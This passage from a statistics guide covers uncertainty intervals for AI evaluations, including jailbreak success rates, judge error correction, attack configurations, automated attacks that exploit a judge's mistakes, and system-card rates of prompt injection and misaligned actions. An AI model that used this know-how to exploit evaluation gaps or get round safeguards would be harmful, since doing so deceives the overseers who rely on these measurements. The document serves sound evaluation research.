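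Evaluators can drop a model at any time based on the scores so far, as long as they don't bring it back. They can't add models later or choose questions based on earlier results.

### What each method has to keep

CELEUS and the method of Hsu and Shekhar need to choose among items, so they don't work on a true stream, where a program can't choose items it has discarded or not yet received. Rank confidence sequences do work on a true stream.

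| Method | What it keeps | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| CELEUS | The whole pool, with the model's answer and the predicted error for each item | Labels or judgments |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Every question, earlier models' results and a prediction for each question | Calls to the new model |
| Khosravi and Huo | Five wealth values per ordered pair of models and running score totals | Calls to models whose place is settled |

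The last method stores about 780,000 wealth values (6.2 megabytes) for 395 models, regardless of the number of questions. On a fixed benchmark, it also needs the total number of questions as an input.

### The dispute over stopping rules

Some statisticians say that repeated looks at the results require no correction. Pilditch (2026) takes this position in *Knowing When to Stop* for optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute. The package computes Bayesian intervals (97% by default) during an evaluation and stops the evaluation once they are as narrow as the user requires, such as five percentage points wide. A second rule can end the evaluation before then if the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

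Pilditch appeals to the Stopping Rule Principle, under which a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the prior and the probability of the observed data. If p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the probability of 720 correct answers in 1,000 is proportional to p⁷²⁰(1 − p)²⁸⁰, whether the evaluator planned 1,000 questions or stopped there because the result looked good. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval is 0.691 to 0.747 in both cases.

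Frequentists answer that coverage describes how often intervals contain the true accuracy across repeated evaluations, which depends on the stopping rule. Anscombe (1963) reports in *Sequential Medical Trials* that Armitage already treated control of such error rates as a primary requirement. With hundreds of results, the uniform-prior interval is almost identical to the ordinary one, so stopping early affects both in nearly the same way. If the true accuracy is exactly 70% and the evaluator looks ten times, stopping if the interval excludes 70%, either interval will wrongly exclude it about 19% of the time.

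Both claims are correct, but they concern different averages. If the true accuracies of many models follow the prior, 95% of the Bayesian intervals contain the true value at the moment of stopping, under any stopping rule. A confidence sequence guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy is. The bets behind the betting interval above in effect use the same uniform prior, and the stronger guarantee widens the interval from 0.691–0.747 to 0.668–0.769.

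A Bayesian can reply that an accuracy of exactly 70% is improbable, and that an interval lying above 70% is usually right about the direction. This reply is less convincing for comparisons, because two versions of a model may perform the same, and the Bayesian would then need a prior that gives some probability to no difference. A confidence sequence is the better choice for safety claims, because the developer has an interest in stopping at a favourable moment and others may dispute the prior.

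Stopping when an interval is narrow does less harm than stopping when it is favourable. When the score is near 50%, the width hardly depends on whether the score is too high or too low. Near 0% or 100%, however, the interval also narrows when chance pushes the score closer to that extreme. optstop partly guards against this by multiplying the width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

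Pilditch tested the package on three kinds of score at three levels of performance, with about 200 items and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, with scores that differed from the full runs by 0.6 percentage points on average. Ten attempts per item is a lot to start with, since repeated answers add little information about the population, and an evaluation that planned fewer would save less. Agreement with the full run is also weak evidence of coverage, because both scores come partly from the same data and could both be wrong.

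In a separate simulation, nominal 94% intervals from the package's model for right-or-wrong scores contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample size and distinguishes between promising a narrow interval and promising coverage. Evaluators who report these intervals should make the same distinction.

Neither approach protects against a misleading item order. If a file is sorted by subject, an evaluation that stops early gives a precise score for only the first few subjects. Pilditch requires random order within each group of items, and Khosravi and Huo require it for a fixed benchmark. The institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default. CELEUS and the method of Hsu and Shekhar draw items at random themselves, with known probabilities.

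Changes in the model are harder to handle. The posterior and the betting interval both assume a constant success rate, which may not hold if a provider updates the model halfway through. The formula of Howard and colleagues remains valid, but its target becomes the average of the success rates so far, each conditional on the results before it. For an agent whose failures come in streaks, this average can differ from the long-run rate. Tracking a changing rate requires a moving average with bands like those of Nagler and colleagues.

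## What an interval on a red-teaming result leaves out

Red-teaming, the attempt to provoke prohibited output, usually produces an attack success rate, and the methods described so far can put an interval around that rate. The interval covers sampling error, the variation that would appear if testers repeated the same procedure with new prompts or new responses.

More attempts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a judge's misclassifications, show what other configurations of an attack would have achieved, or remove the bias from quoting the best of many results. These errors can be much larger than the interval.

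### What the attack success rate counts

Suppose testers have 50 target behaviours, or goals, such as getting a model to write a threatening letter. They write four prompts for each goal and collect five responses to each prompt, which makes 1,000 attempts. If 30 attempts succeed, spread over 20 prompts and 10 goals, the attack success rate could be any of these:

| Denominator | Calculation | Attack success rate |
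|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 30/1,000 | 3% |
| Prompts | 20/200 | 10% |
| Goals | 10/50 | 20% |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed, but published rates for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) usually give the share of goals achieved.

A success rate per goal depends on how many attempts each goal gets. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This calculation doesn't work if the 1% is an average over goals with different success rates. If half the goals never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, the average is still 1%, but only about 43% of goals succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The calculation also fails when attempts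 are correlated, for example because testers learn from earlier responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which an attack allowed 392 responses per goal scored 89% and another allowed only one scored 31%. In their own test, they gave a model 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88%, give or take 4 points, for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts per goal. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success may have come from the number of attempts.

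The sample size for a rate per goal is the number of goals, so more attempts at the same 50 goals raise the rate but leave the sample size at 50. For a rate per attempt, repeated attempts at one goal form a cluster.

### One set of responses, four results

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, 100 times each without changing the wording. They counted a request as a success if the evaluation procedure accepted at least one response, or the response it had selected as the best. The Wilson intervals below treat the requests as a sample of 50:

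| Procedure | Successful requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| Model judge with written criteria | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| Manual review (estimate) | 42% | 29% to 56% |

The phrase check accepts any response without a listed refusal phrase, including incoherent text. Its interval doesn't overlap with the other three. The manual figure is one author's informal estimate based on subjective criteria, so it isn't definitive either. Nobody had independently validated the model judge for this task.

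The same study compared eight attacks on three models. For one attack, the average success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase check and 2.7% according to the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of the responses and found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it. The classifier was sometimes stricter than the model judge and sometimes more lenient. For another attack, it found no successes, while the success rate according to the model judge was 37.3%.

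Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of success, so testers have to define success before they can measure a judge's error rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many take their criteria from earlier data sets, classifiers or judge prompts without stating what those criteria are. It also ran eight evaluators on identical responses. The choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks.

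### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once there is a definition, two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, se, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Specificity, sp, is the share of unsuccessful responses that the judge correctly rejects. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports real successes at a rate of se × p and false ones at a rate of (1 − sp)(1 − p). The judged rate q is therefore

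q = se × p + (1 − sp)(1 − p) = p(se + sp − 1) + 1 − sp

Solving for p gives

p = (q + sp − 1)/(se + sp − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 10% of responses as successful, the corrected rate is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 59 are real successes, and the judge marks 53 of them as successful. It also marks about 47 of the 941 unsuccessful responses as successful, so nearly half of the 100 reported successes are false.

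Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add the uncertainty in se and sp, which testers have to estimate from responses that people have also labelled. With n judged responses, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, the standard error is approximately

√(q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁) / (se + sp − 1)

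Only the first term shrinks as the number of judged responses grows. Suppose the testers also label 200 random responses, of which 12 are successes and 188 are failures. The 95% intervals are then:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Judged rate from 1,000 responses, uncorrected | 8.1% to 11.9% |
| Corrected, if se and sp were known exactly | 3.7% to 8.1% |
| Corrected, with se and sp from the 200 labels | 1.6% to 10.1% |
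| The same, with unlimited judged responses | 2.2% to 9.5% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 2.7% to 9.3% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain 5.9%. In this example, the human labels alone do better than the corrected judge, even with unlimited judged responses. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. A judge is most likely to be worth using when it is very accurate and the true rate is near 50%. When successes are rare, testers with a budget for human labels might be better off without a judge.

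These normal approximations are rough with only 12 successes. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments to the counts for this reason. They simulated 10,000 evaluations at each true rate, using a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and their intervals had close to 95% coverage. Intervals that weren't corrected for the judge's errors had almost no coverage, except at a few true rates where its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

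The correction can also return a negative rate. A judged rate of 3% with a specificity of 0.95 gives −2.4%, because false positives alone should have produced 5%. The specificity estimate may be wrong, or the judge may have made unusually few mistakes by chance. Lee and colleagues cut off their interval at zero.

When results arrive as a stream, the program needs only the number of responses, the number judged successful, and a random subset of responses for people to label. A reservoir sample can supply that subset if the testers are allowed to keep the text.

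### When the error rates don't transfer

The correction works only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled responses as on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if successes are more common in one set than in the other. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge accuracy depended heavily on the combination of attack and target model, and also differed between individual behaviours. Error rates measured on one attack may therefore be wrong for another.

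A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two systems and still make one look more vulnerable than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the judged success rate is 60%. On the other, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so the judged rate is 46%. With enough attempts, this difference would be significant on a standard test, although the systems are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's performance separately for each system and attack.

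A success rate measured per goal needs judge error rates that are also measured per goal. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of unsuccessful responses would report at least one success for 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if no attempt succeeded. The calculation assumes independent errors. A judge that misreads one response to a goal will probably misread similar ones, so the actual share of goals wrongly counted as successes is probably smaller. The safest check is to have people label whole goals, with all their attempts, and compare their labels with the judge's.

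### Is one minus accuracy a confidence interval?

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack and scores the responses automatically. They ran 25 attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They compared Garak's own evaluators, most of which look for fixed patterns in the text, with a general model judge. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those.

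A separate model served as the verifier for those 22 categories. The model judge agreed with the verifier on 89% of responses and Garak's evaluators agreed with it on 72%, although Garak's evaluators did better in four categories. Erez and colleagues then drew a band around each of the model judge's success rates, extending on either side by one minus the judge's accuracy. They report bands of up to ±33%, but their table of accuracies implies a band of about ±40 points for one category, where the judge and the verifier agreed on only 59.5% of responses.

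The paper's appendix calls these bands confidence intervals, but they are bounds on bias. If the judge makes FP false-positive and FN false-negative errors on N responses, its success rate differs from the verifier's by

(FP − FN)/N

The judge's rate and the verifier's rate on the same responses can't differ by more than (FP + FN)/N, which is one minus the judge's accuracy. A band extending that far on either side of the judge's rate therefore always contains the verifier's rate. The band has no confidence level, such as 95%, and it doesn't get narrower with more responses. It also leaves out sampling error. When the judge and the verifier agree on all 100 responses in a category, the band has zero width, but another 100 prompts could still give a different rate.

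The bound is often much too wide. If a judge makes five false-positive and five false-negative errors in 100 responses, the bound is ±10 points, even though the errors cancel out and the measured success rate is exactly right. The bound is also unnecessary once the verifier has labelled every response, because the success rate can be calculated from those labels. It is more useful for later runs without a verifier, provided the judge's accuracy stays the same. Even then, an accuracy averaged over several models may not give a valid bound for each model.

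The band also leaves out the verifier's errors. Erez and colleagues compared the verifier's labels with the first author's on 200 responses. The two agreed on 93%, with ten false positives and four false negatives from the verifier, so the success rate from its labels was three percentage points higher than the rate from the human labels. A bound relative to human judgment would have to add the verifier's rate of disagreement with people, which was 7% in this sample.

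### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings, and testers often report results for only one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two kinds of attack on the same 100 prompts. They tried nine configurations of attack A and 36 of attack B. For each model, they compared the best single configuration with the union, which is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeded:

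| Attack and model | Mean | Best configuration | Union | Gap between best and union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 19 points |
| A, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 18 points |
| B, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 19 points |
| B, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 33 points |
| B, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

For attack B on Mistral-7B, the 95% Wilson interval for the best configuration is 72% to 87%. This interval describes only that configuration, so it contains neither the mean across configurations (15.9%) nor their union (100%).

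Maple and colleagues interpret the gaps as evidence that different configurations succeed on different prompts, but the union also has more attempts per prompt. If every prompt had a 17% chance of success per attempt, three attempts with one configuration would be enough to reach 43%. For attack A on Mistral-7B, the three strongest versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 93% of prompts, more than the 88% observed. To measure what variety adds, testers would have to run the best configuration as many times as there are configurations in the union and compare the results.

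The mean depends on which configurations the testers include. In attack B on Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded, and without them the mean would be 21% instead of 7%. The union is less sensitive to useless configurations, but it can only grow as testers add more, so it is a lower limit on what a wider search would find.

The number and arrangement of attempts are also part of the configuration. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the same model. Under the original settings, the first attack scored 64% and the second 32%. When they limited both to five candidate responses per goal, the scores were 16% and 66%. The change also cut the first attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on responses may not be the only cause of the reversal.

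### Quoting the best of many attacks

Suppose testers try 20 attacks on 100 prompts each, and every attack has a true success rate of 20%. If the results are independent, the highest score will, by chance, average about 28%. An ordinary 95% Wilson interval around that score will contain the true 20% only about half the time.

More prompts per attack reduce this bias, but more attacks increase it. Attacks tested on the same prompts usually do well or badly together, which makes the bias smaller than in this example. The bias is also small when one attack is far better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which one wins. Maple and colleagues selected and scored the best configurations in their study on the same 100 prompts, so those configurations would probably have somewhat lower rates on new prompts.

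Testers can remove the bias by choosing the best attack on one set of prompts and then running only that attack on a new set from the same source. The interval from the new set has its usual coverage, because luck on the first set does not affect the new results. Collecting new responses to the old prompts is not enough, since the attack may have won because those particular prompts suited it.

The same problem occurs when an automated attack uses a judge to improve its prompts and the same judge scores the final result. The search then tends to find responses that exploit the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a separate evaluator for the final score where possible. In their own study, two of the attacks used the model that later served as the judge.

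### Which population the interval describes

Testers choose each attempt because they expect it to succeed, often after reading the last response. Most ordinary users don't try to get prohibited output, and those who do may be less skilled or less persistent. A 20% success rate in red-teaming therefore doesn't mean that 20% of conversations, or even 20% of users' attempts, would produce such output. Estimating either share requires a random sample of real conversations or attempts.

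An interval needs a defined population and a repeatable procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues propose specifying a probabilistic threat model, made up of the criteria for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. If testers draw goals at random from that distribution and attack each one by the same procedure, the interval is for the success rate over the whole distribution. Testers can adapt their attempts within a goal, because each goal contributes only one result.

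The goals must also come from the population that the testers claim to study. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a published benchmark used to test for prohibited political activities. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the provider's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly would not. The benchmark had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even a very narrow interval around those rates would give little information about prohibited behaviour.

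In open-ended red-teaming, the natural unit is often a whole campaign by one tester or team. Kaur warns that counting adaptive attempts as independent multiplies the sample size by the number of attempts per campaign. If ten testers make 30 attempts each without success, the sample size is ten campaigns, not 300 attempts. The upper limit on the success rate per campaign is then 30.8%, as with the ten prompt templates earlier. This limit applies only to testers with similar skills and the same amount of time.

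How much a campaign without successes reveals also depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. A procedure that would succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one is nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable model. If it would succeed in 90% of campaigns against both, a failed campaign doesn't help to tell them apart. Kaur notes that an attack success rate measures only how often the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and that almost no studies report how often it succeeds against an acceptable one.

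Some red-teaming doesn't need an interval. A single confirmed success proves that a model can produce the prohibited output, however the testers found it. They can report the example and their method without claiming to know how common such failures are.

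## How to report the interval

Most readers of an evaluation see only the published score or rate, so they can't judge its precision unless the evaluators give an interval and say what kind it is.

### How often papers and system cards give intervals

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is widely cited for the figure that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran statistical tests. The 445 papers introduced benchmarks for language models and came from the proceedings of six machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts reviewed them. In the results section, the 16% covers papers that used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests", so a paper with error bars but no test also counts. The recommendations section shortens this to "any statistical testing", which is the version others repeat. The share that ran a test is therefore at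 most 16%.

The percentage is also somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers each coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement on the review questions was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a missing uncertainty analysis doesn't mean the reported differences are noise. A 20-point difference on 5,000 independent questions is convincing without an error bar.

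Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, similarly complains that AI developers and leaderboards nearly always show error bars of one standard error, usually without a clear label. He reports that the data company Scale AI calls its plus-or-minus figures only a "range", and that the research group Epoch AI labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. The only chart he found with labelled 95% intervals was by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

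Two system cards, which are developers' descriptions of a new model's tests, only partly support the complaint. Both date from September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives labelled 95% intervals in its table of jailbreak tests, but other results have none. For example, hidden instructions in outside content succeeded at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for an earlier model, and neither rate has an interval. The table of misaligned actions in simulated workplaces contains several rates of 0.0% but no number of trials, so readers can't calculate an upper limit. OpenAI also calls one decline "not statistically significant" without naming the test.

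Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is similarly mixed. Some charts have labelled 95% intervals, the main table of capabilities has none, and the text gives standard errors for two benchmarks of work in a computer terminal. Those standard errors show why a label alone isn't enough:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Attempts | Fable 5.1's score | Reported standard error, all models | Standard error if attempts were independent |
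|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 990 | 55.8% | 1.6 to 2 points | 1.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 700 | 52.6% | 3.5 to 4.5 points | 1.9 points |

The last column applies the formula for a proportion to Fable 5.1's score. The result matches the reported figure on the first benchmark, as it does for Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9% in 660 attempts. Anthropic therefore probably treated repeated attempts at a task as independent on the first benchmark, but allowed for differences between tasks on the second. It attributes the larger standard error to science tasks that a model solves either almost always or almost never. If the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 differ as much, its standard error for the wider population of tasks is about 4 points.

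### How readers misread a bar of one standard error

*Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) notes that error bars of 1.96 standard errors and of one standard error are both common. For 720 correct answers in 1,000, the 1.96-standard-error bar runs from 0.692 to 0.748. The one-standard-error bar runs from 0.706 to 0.734 and has only about 68% coverage. If 74% of the variance lies between questions, 0.706 to 0.734 is also the approximate 95% interval for the fixed set of questions. Readers can't tell which interval is shown unless it is labeled.

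Many readers also take a gap between two bars as proof of a difference. If two equally good models answer separate question sets of the same size, their one-standard-error bars will fail to overlap about 16% of the time, and their 95% intervals only about 0.6% of the time. A difference can therefore be significant even when the 95% intervals overlap slightly.

Researchers misread error bars too. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals moved two means on a screen until they judged the difference to be just significant. Many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. Many also overlooked whether the two means came from independent groups, which matters when two models answer the same questions. The study didn't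 cover AI researchers, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Standard errors or confidence intervals

Miller recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, as other sciences do, along with the number of questions and clusters. This takes little space, and other people can combine the figures. If two teams report scores for different models on separate random samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is

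√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For scores of 0.72 and 0.69 with standard errors of 0.0142 and 0.0146, the standard error of the difference is 0.0204. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore −1.0 to 7.0 percentage points.

Arawjo argues for labelled 95% intervals because people can read them without converting anything. A standard error is also not enough to build a good interval when there are few items or failures are rare, since it is zero if no attempt fails.

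The two positions are compatible. Arawjo also wants developers to report standard errors, but not to draw them as error bars, and Miller gives the formula for turning a standard error into an interval. A table can include both the standard error and the interval. A chart should show 95% intervals and label them.

Arawjo would also replace ordinary error bars with a band that is solid over the 95% interval and fades out towards the 99.9% interval. He bases this on experiments in which readers drew more accurate conclusions from gradual shading than from bars with sharp ends, but he reports no such experiment with his own version. If the limits are bootstrap percentiles, the band needs more replicates than ordinary error bars, because only one replicate in 2,000 lies beyond each end of a 99.9% interval.

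### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together, because some questions are hard for both. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. If r is this correlation, the variance of the difference between the two mean scores is

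SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Here is an example with invented results for 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 620 | 100 |
| A wrong | 70 | 210 |

Model A scores 0.72 and model B scores 0.69 on the same 1,000 questions. A's score minus B's is 1 on 100 questions, −1 on 70 and 0 on the rest. The mean difference is 0.03, and the variance of the differences is 0.17 − 0.03² = 0.169. The standard error is √(0.169/1,000) = 0.0130, and the 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The correlation between the two models' scores is 0.59, and the formula with r gives the same standard error.

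The unpaired interval for the same scores, −1.0 to 7.0 points, included zero. If each model answered separate questions, matching the precision of the paired comparison would take about 2,460 questions per model. The separate 95% intervals for the two models, 0.692 to 0.748 and 0.661 to 0.719, overlap widely and would mislead anyone who compared them by eye. *Inference by Eye* (Cumming and Finch, 2005) advises readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest, which for a comparison means an interval for the difference.

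The same variance helps with planning. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, Miller gives a formula that simplifies to

n = 7.85 × (variance of the item differences) / δ²

In his example the variance is 1/9, and detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. With the variance of 0.169 above, it would take about 1,475. Bean and colleagues include a justification of the sample size in their checklist for new benchmarks.

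The simplest way to compare two models on a stream is to score both models' answers to each item together. For right-or-wrong scores, the program needs only the number of items, the number that only the first model got right, and the number that only the second got right. For partial credit, it can apply Welford's update to the differences between the two models' scores. If the items form clusters, the clustered formula also works on these differences.

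If the models run at different times, the program can seed the bootstrap weights with each item's identifier, or with its cluster's. Each item then has the same weight for both models in a given replicate, and subtracting model B's score from model A's gives that replicate's difference. In the example, the standard deviation of these differences would be about 0.013. With unrelated weights, it would be about 0.020, as if the models had answered different questions.

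The evaluator has to save the replicates in their original order, because sorting them to find percentiles destroys the pairing. The hash function, the random number generator and the identifiers must also stay the same. The evaluator can then compare the saved replicates with those of a future model. Live traffic usually isn't paired, because each prompt goes to only one model, so a paired comparison requires sending copies of the prompts to the second model.

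### What evalci computes and how its developer tested it

*evalci* presents a Python library that performs such comparisons on a stored table of item scores. The library can read the output of two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. For one model, it computes Wilson, exact and bootstrap intervals, and the bootstrap can resample whole clusters. It can also estimate how many items a comparison needs.

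The library offers three paired tests for comparing two models. The first randomly swaps the models' scores on individual questions and counts how often a difference as large as the observed one appears. The second tests the difference by bootstrapping. The third, McNemar's test, uses only the questions that exactly one model got right. In the example above, it gives a p-value of 0.026, meaning equally good models would show a difference at least this large about 2.6% of the time. Each test comes with a bootstrap interval for the difference. For many models, the library corrects for the number of comparisons.

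The developer compared his code's results for the Wilson and exact intervals, McNemar's test and the corrections with those from statsmodels, an established statistics library. He checked the swapping test against an enumeration of all possible swaps in small samples. He simulated 200 data sets to check the coverage of the bootstrap intervals. With only 200, the estimated coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so this check would catch a serious mistake but not a small shortfall. The paper lists no checks of the clustered intervals or the sample-size calculations. The checks are good evidence that the code follows the standard formulas, but the user still has to choose a suitable method.

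The paper also applies the library to nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant. The results for individual questions were not public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. According to the paper, this can only overstate the number of non-significant gaps.

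The overstatement is probably large. The three gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each is significant on its own under the formula for independent scores. With a correlation of only 0.3 between the models' question scores, all three would remain significant after the correction. Either published per-question results or saved replicates with shared weights would have settled the matter.

### What to state

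Bean and colleagues accept that confidence intervals may sometimes be too expensive to compute. That can be true of repeated runs, but an interval from a single run over many items needs almost no extra computing. The following details let a reader interpret it:

- Target population. The evaluator should say whether the interval is for these items or for a wider population, and describe that population.
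- Sample size. This includes the number of items, the number of clusters and the number of attempts per item. For an attack success rate, readers also need to know whether the denominator counts attempts, prompts or goals.
- Method. "Bootstrap" is too vague, because resampling answers within each question gives an interval for the fixed set, while resampling questions gives one for the population. If the method uses random weights, the report should say which results shared a weight.
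- Number of replicates, B. It tells readers how much noise the resampling added.
- Confidence level, and whether the limit is one-sided.
- Order and stopping. Readers need to know whether the items were in random order and whether their number was fixed beforehand. An evaluator who watched the results and could stop at any time should report a confidence sequence.
- Judge error. The report should name the judge, give its measured error rates with the number of labels behind them, and say whether the interval allows for them.
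- Retained data. A reader who doubts the result needs to know what is left to check.

### What to save when the results must go

Evaluators should keep every item's score if they can. If they can't, they should save the totals for each cluster or, failing that, the replicates. Cluster totals are the number of results and the sum of scores for each cluster. They leave more questions open to later analysis:

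| Later question | Cluster totals | Replicates |
|---|---|---|
| What is the 99% interval? | Yes | Yes, with enough replicates |
| How does another model compare on the same items? | Yes | Yes, if the weights match |
| What is the score without one faulty cluster? | Yes | No |
| What is the score without one faulty item? | No | No |
| What is the score on a category that nobody tracked? | Only if it consists of whole clusters | No |
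| What is the median item score? | No | No |
| Would another judge agree? | No | No |

Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in one coding benchmark because the original program failed too many of the tests. An evaluator could easily make that correction after the run if they had saved cluster totals, since each task is its own cluster, but not if they had saved only replicates.

Neither kind of summary can reveal dependence between neighbouring results. For that, the program also has to save totals for consecutive blocks.

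### Two model reports

All numbers in these two reports are invented. The first is for a benchmark score:

> Model A answered 74.0% of the questions correctly (standard error 1.3 points, 95% interval 71.4% to 76.6%). The interval applies to questions about passages of this kind, not only those in the test. The test has 2,000 questions on 400 passages. The model answered each question once, in random order, and the evaluators fixed the number of questions beforehand. The standard error comes from a Poisson bootstrap with 1,000 replicates and one weight per passage, seeded with the passage's identifier. Model B scored 71.5% on the same questions. The difference is 2.5 points (standard error 1.1 points, 95% interval 0.3 to 4.7 points), calculated from replicates that used the same weights for both models. A program compared the answers with a key. A person checked 200 of its decisions and found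 no mistakes, so its error rate is probably below 1.5% (one-sided 95% limit). The intervals do not account for grading mistakes. The evaluators kept the replicates and each model's totals per passage, but not the individual answers or scores.

The second is for a red-teaming rate. It uses a Wilson interval, so there are no replicates to report:

> The attack achieved 24 of 300 goals against Model A, or 8.0% (95% Wilson interval 5.4% to 11.6%). The testers drew the goals at random from a list of 4,000, and the interval estimates the attack's success rate on that list, not how often ordinary users obtain prohibited output. A goal counts as achieved if any of up to 20 attempts succeeded. The testers chose the attack's settings on 100 other goals and fixed the number of goals and the limit on attempts beforehand. The attack program started each goal without any memory of earlier ones. Two people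 labelled every goal using written criteria. They disagreed about nine, and a third person counted three of these as achieved. Counting all nine would raise the rate to 10.0%, and counting none would lower it to 7.0%. The interval does not include this uncertainty. The testers kept the labels and the number of attempts for each goal but deleted the responses, so nobody can label them again.

If the attack had achieved none of the 300 goals, the first sentence should give the exact interval, 0% to 1.2%, next to the rate of 0%.
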